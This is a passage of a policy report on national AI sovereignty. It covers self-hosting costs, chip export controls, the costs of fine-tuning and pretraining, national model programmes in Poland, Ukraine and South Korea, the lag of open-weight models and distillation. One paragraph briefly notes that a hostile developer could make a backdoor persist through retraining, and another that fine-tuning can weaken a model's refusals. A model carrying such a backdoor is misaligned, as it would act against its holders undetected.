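Published comparisons often favour self-hosting more strongly, usually because they assume heavier use. *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* (2026) describes a mid-sized hospital that could replace a $900,000 annual API bill with a single $150,000 server. This hospital sends 15 requests per second for twelve hours a day, or 648,000 a day, which would be 216 per person with a staff of 3,000. The $900,000 is also based on the prices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. At the current API price of MiniMax M3, an open-weight model, the same volume would cost about $109,000 a year. The server would still be cheaper over several years, but not if the hospital had to hire someone to maintain it.

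*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) compared the actual costs of API use and self-hosting for one programmer at Pegatron, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer. The programmer used Claude Opus over an API for 28 days, then spent another 28 days using GLM-5.1 and its successor GLM-5.2, open-weight models that ran on four of the company's own accelerators. Others also used the machine, and self-hosting was 40.1 per cent cheaper when Pegatron counted only a share of the machine's cost. It was 43.8 per cent more expensive when the full cost was assigned to the programmer's work.

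Wani and colleagues work for Lenovo, which sells servers, but they also warn that APIs may remain cheaper for organisations whose use is low or comes in bursts. For most single ministries, the case for self-hosting therefore rests on security, and the way to make it affordable is to share the system with other organisations.

### Inference sovereignty

A state can organise that sharing through a national computing centre. Woodward and Rogoyski call this "inference sovereignty", meaning infrastructure under domestic control that runs open-weight or licensed models for government and critical services. They estimate its cost at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, compared with billions for training a leading model. They drew this order-of-magnitude estimate from other people's work and do not itemise it.

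At the Lenovo figure of $1.013 million per server, $50 million would pay for 49 servers over five years. These would hold 392 accelerators, enough for six clusters of the size that Moonshot recommends for K3. On the assumptions above, they could answer roughly 98 requests per second. If demand were perfectly even, that would be enough for about 280,000 civil servants each making ten requests in an eight-hour day. Buildings, network equipment and staff would cost extra. A small or medium-sized country could afford this, which supports Woodward and Rogoyski's view that running models is within reach of states that could never train a frontier model.

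They also report that most of the economic value and nearly all of the legal exposure come from running models, although most of the money governments announce is for training them. A state with a limited budget would therefore do better to build inference capacity first, though it would still have to buy the accelerators from abroad.

### Imported chips

Woodward and Rogoyski find that even the richest national programmes import their accelerators. The Gulf states' data centres run on American chips under American export conditions, and the European Union's planned "gigafactories" would also depend on imported processors. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, found that Nvidia had helped to set up what it calls AI factories in 25 countries. They concluded that such packages often change how a country depends on American companies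 without ending that dependence. This dependence can cause delays, as it did when US export controls on Nvidia chips held up Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

The United States tightened its controls again in November 2026. On 16 November the Commerce Department filed a rule on remote access to advanced chips, which took effect three days later. Sales of the best US AI chips to China were already banned, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. The department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), said the rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Tang (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

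*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes two changes that matter to holders. The first requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement depends on who the customer is, so a European ministry that runs a Chinese model for its own staff would not seem to trigger it, but a national computing centre that rented spare capacity to a Chinese company might.

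Under the second change, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, because Washington sees a high risk that the chips will be diverted. The rule exempts sales to qualifying companies with American headquarters, as long as the seller reports them. If the Brazilian government wanted its own servers for K3, its supplier would have to wait for Washington's permission. An American cloud company could bring the same chips into Brazil without a licence and rent them to the government. The rule therefore makes renting easier than owning, even though renting leaves the government more dependent.

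A chip embargo takes effect much more slowly than the cut-off of June 2026 did. Export controls can stop new deliveries, but servers that a country already owns keep running. The holder would feel the loss as machines failed, demand grew and newer models needed more memory. If servers last five years, the accounting life used by Wani and colleagues, a country that had just bought its servers would have several years to find another supplier or settle the dispute. It could extend that time by storing spare parts. Chinese accelerators would be an obvious alternative, but buying them would make the country dependent on China instead.

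### The case for smaller models

An organisation can avoid much of this expense by holding a smaller model. Ferrari (2026), in *The best AI you can own is Chinese*, argues that almost no organisation needs a general-purpose model. A logistics firm, for example, does not need a model that can design rockets, and a small open-weight model fine-tuned on the firm's own data can do its work better than a large hosted one. The hardware is easy to buy. Ferrari describes new laptops with up to 128 gigabytes of memory, which can run models of about 120 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, a model of that size takes up about 60 gigabytes.

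Picking out findings from radiology reports is a good example of a narrow task. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026) examined models that do this and estimated, from published speeds for a 12-billion-parameter model, that one data-centre card could process 4,500 reports an hour. A hospital has good reason to do this work on its own machine, because the work is repetitive, the categories are fixed and the reports contain private data.

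Running a small model on your own hardware does not always save money, because companies also host small models very cheaply. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) calculated how long a $2,000 RTX 5090 takes to pay for itself. In one of its comparisons, an office that processed a million tokens a day would need 24 years to recover the cost. At 30 million tokens a day, which the study describes as normal for a small team, it would need less than ten months. But $2,000 is so little that a clinic might buy the card as insurance even if it never recovered the cost.

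The weakness of Ferrari's argument is that an organisation's work changes. A model tuned to classify radiology reports will not help a hospital answer a legal complaint or repair its booking software. An organisation with ten narrow tasks may need to tune, test and maintain ten models. Ferrari also offers no measurements for the claim that tuned small models beat large ones. Small models can also lose some of their cost advantage on harder problems. Wani and colleagues cite research in which small reasoning models wrote disproportionately long chains of reasoning to make up for their lower ability.

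Even a modest difference in ability can mean many more repairs in demanding work. In Peng and colleagues' study, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index of ability and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56. The study followed one programmer, and 74.9 per cent of the changes he or she saved with the GLM models were repairs, compared with 45.9 per cent with Claude. The programmer also used different coding software in each period, so the difference cannot be attributed to the model alone, and results from one person may not apply to others. A model small enough to run on a desktop graphics card would probably have done worse than GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters.

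In cyber defence, Woodward and Rogoyski think that sorting security logs, deciding which flaws to patch first and reviewing code are largely possible without a frontier model. They do not think this puts a country on equal terms with attackers who use stronger models. A security agency could reasonably keep small models for its daily work, but it would also want a larger model in reserve and the servers to run it.

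## Changing a model versus being able to make one

A ministry that holds Kimi K3's weights can train the model further on national case law, but the weights alone are not enough to make Kimi K4. Moonshot AI published the weights but kept the training data and the experience its staff gained in making the model. How much a holder can change a model depends on the resources it can supply. The work ranges from an afternoon of writing instructions to months of training on a thousand chips.

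### Ways to change a model

Suppose a justice ministry in a country of five million people wants a model to answer its staff's questions about national law. The cheapest approach leaves the weights unchanged. An engineer writes standing instructions that the program puts before every question (prompting) and adds a search system that finds relevant passages in the ministry's documents and attaches them to the question (retrieval). The model can then quote a statute passed last week, and when parliament amends the statute, the ministry only has to replace a file. This takes well-organised documents and a few software engineers. It will not make the model fluent in a language it writes badly. A customer of a closed model can also use prompting and retrieval over an API.

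Fine-tuning changes the weights, usually with thousands of examples of good answers. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes the 77,000 instructions and 100,000 items showing which answers people prefer that were assembled for Poland's national models. The ministry would need lawyers to write and check its examples, and a handful of machine-learning engineers. Fine-tuning works well for style, format and narrow tasks, such as drafting a decision in the ministry's layout or sorting petitions by subject. It is unreliable for teaching a legal code, because the examples cover only a small part of the code and the model may learn a lawyer's confident tone without the knowledge. It can also unintentionally weaken other abilities, including the refusal of harmful requests. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reports that such forgetting in large models tends to be gradual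 and hard to detect.

If the model writes the national language badly, the ministry needs continued pretraining. This resumes the model's original training, in which it learned to predict the next token, using billions of tokens of new text. It can improve the model's command of a whole language or field. The Polish corpus had 140 billion tokens. Building such a corpus takes linguists, data engineers and copyright lawyers, and training on it takes far more computing than fine-tuning. To limit forgetting, trainers mix in text similar to what the model originally learned from. The developers of most open-weight models do not publish that text, so a holder has to guess at the mixture.

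Continued pretraining normally leaves the architecture unchanged. The tokeniser, the component that splits text into tokens, is also awkward to replace, because the model has to learn new numbers for each added token. This matters for smaller languages such as Ukrainian or Finnish, because a tokeniser designed mainly for English breaks their words into many pieces, so the same document takes more tokens and costs more to process.

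A holder whose model works well but costs too much to run can distil it into a smaller one by training the small model on the large one's answers. The holder needs a good collection of questions, engineers who can filter out bad answers, and computing time to run the large model. At 2,000 tokens a second, a server would take about six days to generate a billion tokens of answers. The small model will usually do worse than the large one on tasks the answers do not cover. Chen and colleagues avoided large-scale distillation partly because the new model can rarely surpass the one it learns from.

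Only pretraining from scratch lets a developer choose the architecture, the tokeniser and every document in the training data. It starts from random weights and needs trillions of tokens. For a large model it also needs a thousand or more accelerators, and staff who know what to do when the run goes wrong.

### The arithmetic of training

A simple formula gives the approximate amount of computing:

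training operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Two of the six operations are also needed to run the model. The other four come from working backwards through the layers to calculate how each weight should change.

The example is a model with 37 billion active parameters, pretrained on 15 trillion tokens. Both figures are close to those for DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024. The table is based on the assumption that each chip performs 250 trillion useful operations per second and rents for $7 an hour, close to the price Patil used for an H100.

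| Job | Tokens | Operations | Chip-hours | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100 million | 2.2 × 10¹⁹ | 25 | $170 |
| Continued pretraining on a corpus the size of Poland's | 140 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | 35,000 | $240,000 |
| Pretraining from scratch | 15 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 million | $26 million |

Pretraining takes 150,000 times as much computing as fine-tuning because it uses 150,000 times as many tokens. A holder of the weights benefits from the $26 million pretraining run without paying for it, and can make a useful change to the model for the price of a restaurant dinner.

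The assumed speed fits a real case, the A.X K1 model that the South Korean telecom operator SK Telecom pretrained from scratch in 2025. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of national AI projects from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, lists 33 billion active parameters, about 10 trillion training tokens and about 73 days of training on between 1,024 and 1,536 H200s. These figures imply 2.0 × 10²⁴ operations over 1.8 to 2.7 million chip-hours, or between 200 and 310 trillion operations per second for each chip.

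The $170 in the table is slightly misleading, because memory limits fine-tuning more than computing power does. In a common set-up, training stores about 16 bytes per parameter: the weight, its latest correction and running averages of earlier corrections. Fine-tuning all 2.8 trillion of Kimi K3's parameters, active or not, would need about 45 terabytes of memory, or 318 H200s, although twelve are enough to load the model. Most holders would instead freeze the weights and train a small set of additional ones, which needs little more memory than running the model but usually changes it less.

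Matching the leaders costs far more than $26 million. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research which found that the cost of training the most advanced models was growing by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a government that can barely afford to train a frontier model today would need 8 to 43 times its current budget to train one in three years.

### What the chip bill leaves out

Costs are unusually well documented for Thomson, a model that the information company Thomson Reuters built by further training Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-397B. Chen and colleagues put the cost of chips for the larger version's final three-week training run at under $450,000. That is about 1 per cent of the roughly $40 million spent on development, which included staff, outside experts and experiments. Most of the money went on research and infrastructure that the company can reuse.

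Some of what that money paid for takes years to build, however large the budget. Poland's consortium began full-scale work early in 2024 and released its first models a year later, but it could draw on language data and tools that the research network CLARIN-PL had been developing since 2006. The network and a Wrocław computing centre had also just installed a cluster with more than 300 H100s. The PLLuM paper has about a hundred authors from six institutions.

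Ukraine started with less, and its work has been slower. Its national model, Siaivo ("radiance"), is adapted from one of Google's open-weight Gemma models. According to InternetUA's *Від "Дії" до "Мрії* (2026), the main difficulty is building the Ukrainian corpus. The team is collecting material from about 90 institutions, and the state archives alone have supplied more than 10 terabytes, some of it still on paper. In November the project was still looking for volunteers to compare machine-read pages with the original scans, correct errors and restore missing lines (InternetUA, *Українців запрошують долучитися до навчання національної мовної моделі «Сяйво»*, 2026). More money could pay for this work, but people would still have to find the documents, settle the rights and check the pages.

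Experience of failure is harder to acquire. In a training run on a thousand chips, some will fail, and the training itself can become unstable, so engineers need software that saves progress, replaces broken machines and alerts them before a week of work is lost. Developers seldom publish failed experiments, so a newcomer may repeat them. The Ukrainian team is practising training, testing and tuning on a 4-billion-parameter model before it attempts the larger one, according to Економічна правда's *"Сяйво" не зійшло за графіком. Як Україна створює національний ШІ*.

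Computing power alone does not guarantee a strong model. By the same formula, the original 70-billion-parameter Apertus, pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens, needed about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is nearly twice as many as a model of DeepSeek V3's dimensions needs, yet V3 is much stronger. V3's mixture-of-experts design, the choice of data and the later training each explain part of the difference.

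### What states have built

*Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (CNAS, 2026) describes 184 government-backed projects that CNAS had indexed by June 2026. About 63 of them built or adapted models. Twenty-five of these disclosed an existing model as their base, and 14 of the 25 used Meta's Llama. Another 21 projects were training models from scratch, more than double the number at the end of 2024. About two-thirds of the from-scratch models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, and all are far behind the frontier.

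Poland's PLLuM belongs to the first group. The consortium used Mistral's models for at least part of its 18-model family and tested the result in an assistant that answers citizens' questions about public services. Kocoń and colleagues wanted a Polish model because Polish usually makes up a very small share of multilingual models' training data, and those models perform worse in specialised fields such as law.

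In Ukraine's project, the telephone company Kyivstar builds and pays for Siaivo, while the digital ministry organises the experts and the data. The partners planned a first version for December 2025, then for the end of spring 2026, and now plan public testing in January 2027. Meanwhile, a Bulgarian research institute, INSAIT, released its own Ukrainian adaptation of Gemma 3, MamayLM, in versions of 4 and 12 billion parameters. It runs on a single graphics processor, and INSAIT reports that it beat open models up to five times its size on Ukrainian tests. Ukraine's ministry coordinated with INSAIT on this release, and INSAIT has since added a version with 27 billion parameters. A state can evidently have much of the adaptation done abroad and still hold the result, although it then learns less about how to do it.

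A national programme can also switch to another supplier's base model. SEA-LION, Singapore's family of models for South-East Asian languages, began in 2023 and has since moved from American base models to Alibaba's Qwen. Text, instructions and tests collected for one base model remain useful with another, so a programme that switches loses its old training runs but keeps the work that took the most labour. CNAS reports that projects in Egypt, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates now use Qwen too.

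The clearest published benefit of Apertus, the model Switzerland trained from scratch, is narrow. CNAS reports that the canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus and got better translations of confidential documents than Meta's Llama Scout produced. The canton benefited, but a comparison with one older Llama model does not show that Switzerland needed to pretrain its own. Ticino might have done as well by fine-tuning Qwen or Gemma, although only Apertus could offer a public record of its training data.

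### South Korea's dispute over "from scratch"

In 2025 South Korea's science ministry began a contest among domestic teams to build models with 95 per cent of the performance of the world's best. The rules excluded fine-tuned foreign models. Teams could use open-source tools, but the ministry expected them to develop the architecture, data and training process themselves and to train the model end to end, as The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reported.

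In January 2026 the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud, one of the five original teams, although its model had passed the performance tests. Naver had taken the model's vision encoder from Qwen. This component turns images into numbers the language model can use. The Asia Business Daily reported that the ministry objected because Naver had used the encoder's weights unmodified. A team that borrowed an open-source component had to reset its weights and retrain them on its own data. Naver answered that it had its own encoder and had made only minimal use of Qwen's. The ministry disregarded this explanation because Naver submitted it after the evaluation had begun.

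The decision divided Korean experts. In Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*, Seong-yeop Lee of Korea University defended the strict rule, arguing that a model for critical national infrastructure must not carry a risk of technological dependence. Kyung-jeon Lee of Kyung Hee University replied that what matters is the right and ability to modify and operate the model independently. He saw no reason for a country with both to insist on training from scratch.

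Kyung-jeon Lee is right about continuity of use. Alibaba could not have switched off the encoder, and Naver said it had a replacement. The ministry's rule makes more sense as a test of skill. Training from random weights proves that a team can carry out the whole process, whereas a team that imports trained weights may have skipped the hardest part. PLLuM, Siaivo and Thomson would all fail that test, though each may serve its users well.

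In August the ministry eliminated Motif Technologies, a start-up that had joined as a replacement. The company's Motif 3 was the strongest of the four remaining models on a widely used general index and the best from any country outside the United States and China, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI* (Lee, 2026). Motif had also designed its own architecture and tokenisers, but it lost marks for usability. The ministry had now rejected one team for borrowing too much and another, which had borrowed little, for being less useful. It is hard for a single contest to select for independence, performance and adoption at once.

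Even Motif 3 fell well short of the 95 per cent performance target. It scored 47 on the index, while the target implied a score above 57 and the leading American models scored 61 to 63, according to Money Today's *Second round of the extended match... Concerns over falling behind global models* (2026). The ministry is now considering whether to put its limited budget into one large model. Meanwhile, it is giving each of the three remaining teams about 1,000 Nvidia B200 accelerators, which cost about 40 billion won, or just under $30 million, per team to rent.

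### Does the dependence wear off?

A holder could in principle keep training the same model for years, building each version on the previous one. Chen and colleagues argue that after a few rounds, the original developer's role becomes "increasingly tenuous and of little relevance". They see sovereignty as a matter of degree and think most organisations will get further by improving an open-weight model than by saving up to train their own.

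Their evidence is Thomson, where a team of no more than three dozen engineers and scientists adapted Qwen in three months, using at most 368 Nvidia B200 GPUs. The team first retrained the model to follow a published set of principles, then continued its pretraining on selected professional text. Next, it trained the model on comparisons between better and worse answers. Finally, it used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for accurate, well-cited work on tasks such as legal research.

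Thomson averaged 78.5 across 24 tests, up from 73.0 for Qwen. Kimi K3 averaged 75.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 79.5. On a test of legal agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, Thomson scored 85.7, up from 70.6 for Qwen. Chen and colleagues estimate that they made up as much as seven months of progress by the best-funded laboratories.

The average makes the improvement look broader than it was. The political neutrality score rose from 51.5 to 97.3, and the score for handling long documents rose from 53.0 to 75.3. These two tests account for just over half of the total gain. Half of the 24 tests concern law and tax, the company's own business. The coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9, while Kimi K3 scored 66.8. Chen and colleagues describe coding as the only area with mild forgetting, but factuality also fell, from 76.2 to 73.7, and robustness from 66.7 to 60.3. A law firm might gladly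 accept these losses in exchange for the gains, but a cyber-defence agency would not.

Part of the gain may also have come from abilities Qwen already had. The researchers made another version, Snowdon, by changing only the base model's values, and it scored 74.6 on long documents. Retraining a model's values should not teach it to read long texts, so Qwen had probably gained the ability from Alibaba's training, but something in its behaviour had kept the ability from showing.

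Some properties from pretraining may survive repeated retraining. Chen and colleagues acknowledge early research suggesting this, from attempts to build safety features that later users cannot remove, but reply that the work is exploratory and that developers have little incentive to make harmless properties permanent. Their reply covers only what a developer does deliberately and in good faith. Biases can persist without anyone intending it, and a hostile developer would have a strong incentive to make a backdoor durable.

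The claim about several generations is also a forecast, since the published results cover only the first generation. A holder training on 140 billion tokens per round would need about 107 rounds to match 15 trillion tokens of original pretraining. Later training can have a large effect for its size, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the original behaviour would remain, but a few rounds will not replace most of what the model learned from its first developer.

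The holder has not needed that developer to keep using and changing its model since the day it downloaded the weights, but it probably still depends on someone to keep up with the field. Suppose Thomson Reuters stayed with its own line of models and a far better open-weight base appeared next year. The company could try to catch up with further training, or it could move its data, tests and methods to the new base and start a new line. Chen and colleagues describe their process as a "model factory" that can take in many different open-weight models, which suggests the second course. A holder with such a factory still needs some developer to keep publishing strong weights, though it no longer has to be Alibaba.

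### Whether to pretrain at home

*Open Source* (2026), a paper from the Tony Blair Institute, says that building national models from scratch is "often an inefficient use of resources". It argues that these models quickly become obsolete and that governments that build them wrongly assume all of AI's value lies in the model. It recommends that governments instead fund national datasets, shared software tools, tests suited to each sector, and the people and infrastructure needed to adapt open models. Oleksandr Bornyakov, then Ukraine's acting digital minister, agreed in the foreword. He wrote that sovereignty means "owning the adaptation layer" and gave this as the reason for choosing Gemma.

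South Korea's results support the argument about obsolescence. Its best model reached about three-quarters of the scores of the leading models, whose developers have since released stronger ones. An adapted foreign model also becomes outdated, but its holder can switch to a better base model for a small fraction of the cost of pretraining.

Governments that pretrain anyway mostly worry about supply. CNAS reports that they fear foreign providers may cut them off, and that fear also extends to open weights. Governments can keep using the copies they have downloaded, but developers may not release later models openly. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a newsletter article by a co-author of the CNAS index, notes that Meta judged its new Muse Spark model unsuitable for open release in its current form. Meta's Llama is the most common base for national models, so many programmes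 may have to find another. The article suggests that some countries will therefore find it more reliable to train from scratch, and that those which publish their weights will give others more models to build on.

If new open models became scarce, the ability to improve an old one would be much more valuable, though the shortage would not make a country able to train a frontier model. A team that can build a corpus, continue pretraining without badly damaging the model and measure what abilities it lost could keep the last good release useful for years. The institute's programme for adapting models would train many of the people needed for this work, provided it went beyond prompts and light fine-tuning.

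Such a team could also pretrain a small model now and then to stay in practice. By the formula, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens needs 4.8 × 10²² operations, or about $370,000 of chip time at the prices in the table. Salaries would cost more. The team would learn less about broken machines and instability at scale than it would from a large run, so a country that expected to need its own big model would have to practise on bigger clusters, preferably shared with its neighbours.

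## How far held models lag, and who decides whether a newer one is released

A country that does not train its own leading model can stay up to date only if someone else keeps publishing weights. Even the newest open-weight models are behind the best closed ones. Estimates for 2026 of this capability lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed model's level of ability, range from about two to ten months. A copy that its holder never replaces falls another month behind every month. The holder has no say in when the next release comes, which depends on a few developers, most of them Chinese, and since October 2026 also on export rules made in Beijing.

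### How researchers measure the lag

Raschka measures a model's lag by counting the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high, on an index that covers models from different years, to when the model's own weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November with a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No open-weight model had done better by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December.

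This method gives the age of the closed model that K3.1 Pro matches, but it cannot predict when an open-weight model will match Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. A state worried about what a rival's laboratory can do in secret should therefore assume a longer lag.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts open-weight models' average lag since January 2026 at four months, or about 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Its earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points. Small errors in the scores can change the estimated lag by months. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when Moonshot released it in April, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months before. If K2.6 had scored two points lower, it would only have matched OpenAI's GPT-5, which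 was then more than eight months old. That lower score is within Epoch's margin of error for K2.6, which runs from 148 to 159.

Timing explains part of the difference between Epoch's four months and the 64 days for K3.1 Pro. Raschka's figures are for the day of release, when the lag is shortest, while an average over time includes the weeks between releases. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and K3.1 Pro followed 100 days later. If no other open-weight model had improved on K3 in the meantime, the lag would have climbed to 195 days before dropping to 64, and would have averaged nearly five months over those 100 days.

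The choice of tests affects the measured lag more. Across 17 benchmarks, open-weight models lag by roughly four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may have unintentionally trained on the public questions or very similar ones. Part of the difference could also be measurement error. Organisations that run private tests often send them to outside hosting companies so that the developer never sees the questions, and those companies sometimes introduce subtle faults that lower a model's score. Even so, a ministry's own work resembles a private test because no developer has trained on its files, so eight to ten months is the safer assumption for planning.

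Researchers disagree on whether the lag is shrinking. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an online chart based on a general index of ability, shows the lag falling from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. On the 17 benchmarks, however, the lag was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. V3 and R1 came out less than a month apart, so the trend depends heavily on which model is the starting point. It also depends on the tests, since a test stops separating good models from better ones once they all score near the maximum. SemiAnalysis therefore divides the history into eras and compares models on the tests that mattered in each.

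### What happens to a copy that nobody replaces

Take a ministry that downloads a model four months behind the best closed one and keeps it for a year. Closed developers have had twelve more months to improve their models, so the copy is now sixteen months behind:

lag of a held copy = lag on the day of download + time since the download

The faster the best models improve, the further a copy sixteen months behind falls short of them. One measure of a model's ability, used by the research organisation METR, is the length of task it can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Mozilla used METR's data to estimate that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4.4 months and that the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore handle tasks 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5), or 1.74, times as long. If the ministry kept its copy for a year, the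 ratio would grow to 2^(16.4 ÷ 5.5), or almost eight. For example, if the best closed model could manage 12-hour tasks on the day of the download, the ministry's copy could manage tasks of about 7 hours. A year later the copy could still manage about 7 hours, while the best closed model could manage 54.

Mozilla concludes that open-weight and closed models can both handle tasks under eight hours. This overstates their ability, because a model fails half the time on tasks at the limit of its range. Mozilla also finds that the length of task that open-weight models can complete half the time doubles every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months. That is hard to believe, because Mozilla also observes that the gap resets with every release cycle.

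A holder can limit the ageing by replacing its copy regularly. If it could always download a model four months behind, replacing its copy every year would keep it between four and sixteen months behind, or ten on average. Replacing it every six months would bring the average down to seven, but the holder would have to repeat its tests and fine-tuning twice as often.

Whether a sixteen-month lag matters depends on who sets the standard for the work. An office that sorts petitions by subject, transcribes hearings or turns forms into database entries needs a fixed level of accuracy, and a model that was accurate enough last year is still accurate enough today. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will take a growing share of such repetitive automation. Retrieval can supply most of the information about recent events that an old model lacks.

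An old copy is a poor choice where an opponent or competitor sets the standard, most clearly in cyber defence. A tax authority's fraud detector has to cope with false invoices written by this year's models, and a software company competes with firms whose programmers use the newest tools. An old copy is also a poor choice for long tasks with little supervision, because small errors accumulate over hours of work. Interconnects describes closed models as continually making more valuable tasks possible, and open models as making tasks cheap once they can do them. A holder with a frozen copy can still do the old tasks but gets none of the new ones.

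### An old copy also becomes expensive

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Some costs have fallen much faster than that average. Scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than eighteen months later, a 750-fold drop. Newer models need less computing to get the same answers, while an unchanged copy of an older model needs as much per answer as it did at first.

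The hospital network that runs Kimi K3 for its staff pays $1,005,000 a year for servers and engineers, about a third less than the $1,533,000 that Moonshot's API would cost. If prices for the same quality fell 13-fold in a year, the network could then buy equally good answers for about $118,000 a year. Its own system would still cost $1,005,000, more than eight times as much. Prices for the hospitals' particular mix of work may fall more slowly than the price of reaching a given benchmark score, but even a two-fold drop would make the API cheaper.

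The network can recover some of this by replacing K3 with a smaller open-weight model that does the same work, if someone publishes one. The new weights would cost nothing, and each server could answer more requests. But the network has already paid for the accelerators and would still need the engineers, so the saving is largest for a holder that is growing or can share its spare capacity.

### Developers who stop publishing

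Many national programmes rely on openly released weights, most often those of Meta's Llama models, but Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026 only as a service. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch's index, while Kimi K2.6, released twelve days later, scored 151.6. Meta therefore withheld the weights of a model that scored higher than any available to download that month. Such decisions can change. Lambert listed Muse beside Llama among the open-weight families in October, and Mozilla noted that a major American laboratory had returned to open weights over the summer.

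Alibaba releases the weights of some models and withholds those of others. In mid-November 2026 it launched Qwen4-Max, which it says rivals the best American models, without releasing the weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). It had done the same with Qwen3-Max in September 2025. Holders of Alibaba's open weights lost little that time, because Qwen3-Max scored 144.9 on Epoch's index and the open Qwen3-235B scored 145.8. They would lose more if Qwen4-Max were well ahead of Alibaba's open models. Singapore's SEA-LION and the other programmes that moved from Llama to Qwen would then have replaced one partly closed supplier with another.

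Success may also weaken a developer's commercial motive for releasing weights. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, notes that Chinese developers publish weights to gain market share. A firm that already has customers has less reason to let rivals host its next model. Interconnects likewise suggests that the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on ability, since only revenue attracts further investment. It also identifies a technical area where closed laboratories could pull ahead, possibly by training directly on their users' feedback. Developers receive much less of that feedback when users run private copies.

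### Distillation and the defences against it

Some American developers and officials say that Chinese open-weight models depend on distillation, which here means training on the answers of closed American models. If they are right, the developers of the closed models have some control over how good open-weight models become, because they can make those answers harder to collect.

A closed model's written reasoning is especially valuable to a distiller, because the new model can then imitate the steps as well as the result. Developers of closed models forbid distillation in their terms, show customers only a summary of the reasoning, and close accounts that appear to be collecting answers systematically. None of these defences is complete, because a distiller can spread its questions over many accounts or buy access through a reseller. A filter strict enough to stop this would also block honest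 customers who send large batches of similar questions.

The evidence that open-weight models depend on distillation is ambiguous. The lag would be short if Chinese laboratories copied each new American model, but also if they were good at building models themselves. The timing of one release is some evidence against the claim that they copy each new model. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights 64 days after Fable 5.1 came out, which left little time to collect answers from that model, train on them and test the result. Moonshot could still have used answers from older models. Distillation also helps mainly with later training, so a laboratory still needs a pretrained model, chips and the engineering to run a 2.8-trillion-parameter model.

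If the lag grew steadily after closed developers tightened their defences against distillation, while chip supplies and budgets stayed the same, that would indicate that distillation had been important. With strong defences in place, holders would probably still get better open-weight models, but more slowly. Closed developers could go further and keep their best models for internal use, which would cut off distillers completely but also prevent everyone else outside the company from using the models.

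### China's Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and its science ministry published Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. Twenty-three concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. According to *Commerce ministry explains the revision of the export catalogue* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua, the proposal would, for example, ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and require a licence to export AI-assisted methods for finding software vulnerabilities.

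The draft thresholds for large models are 10²⁶ training operations, 2 trillion parameters or a place in the global top ten. Assuming a model has to meet only one of them, the compute threshold would cover few open-weight models for now. At six operations per active parameter per token, Kimi K3 would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach it. Epoch's rough estimate for Qwen3-Max is 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a sixth of the threshold. The parameter threshold would cover K3, which has 2.8 trillion, but not DeepSeek V4-Pro, which has 1.65 trillion. The ranking could cover both. In Mozilla's top ten for 1 September, closed models took the first four places and open ones the next four. As models improve, the ranking would always cover the newest and strongest, which keep the lag short.

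Models above the thresholds would not all need the same permission. The ministry's spokesperson told Xinhua that the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country:

| What the Chinese developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Leaves up weights it has already published | Outside the controls |
| Publishes the weights of a new restricted model | Needs a licence, granted almost automatically |
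| Runs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Needs a licence, which can be near-automatic |
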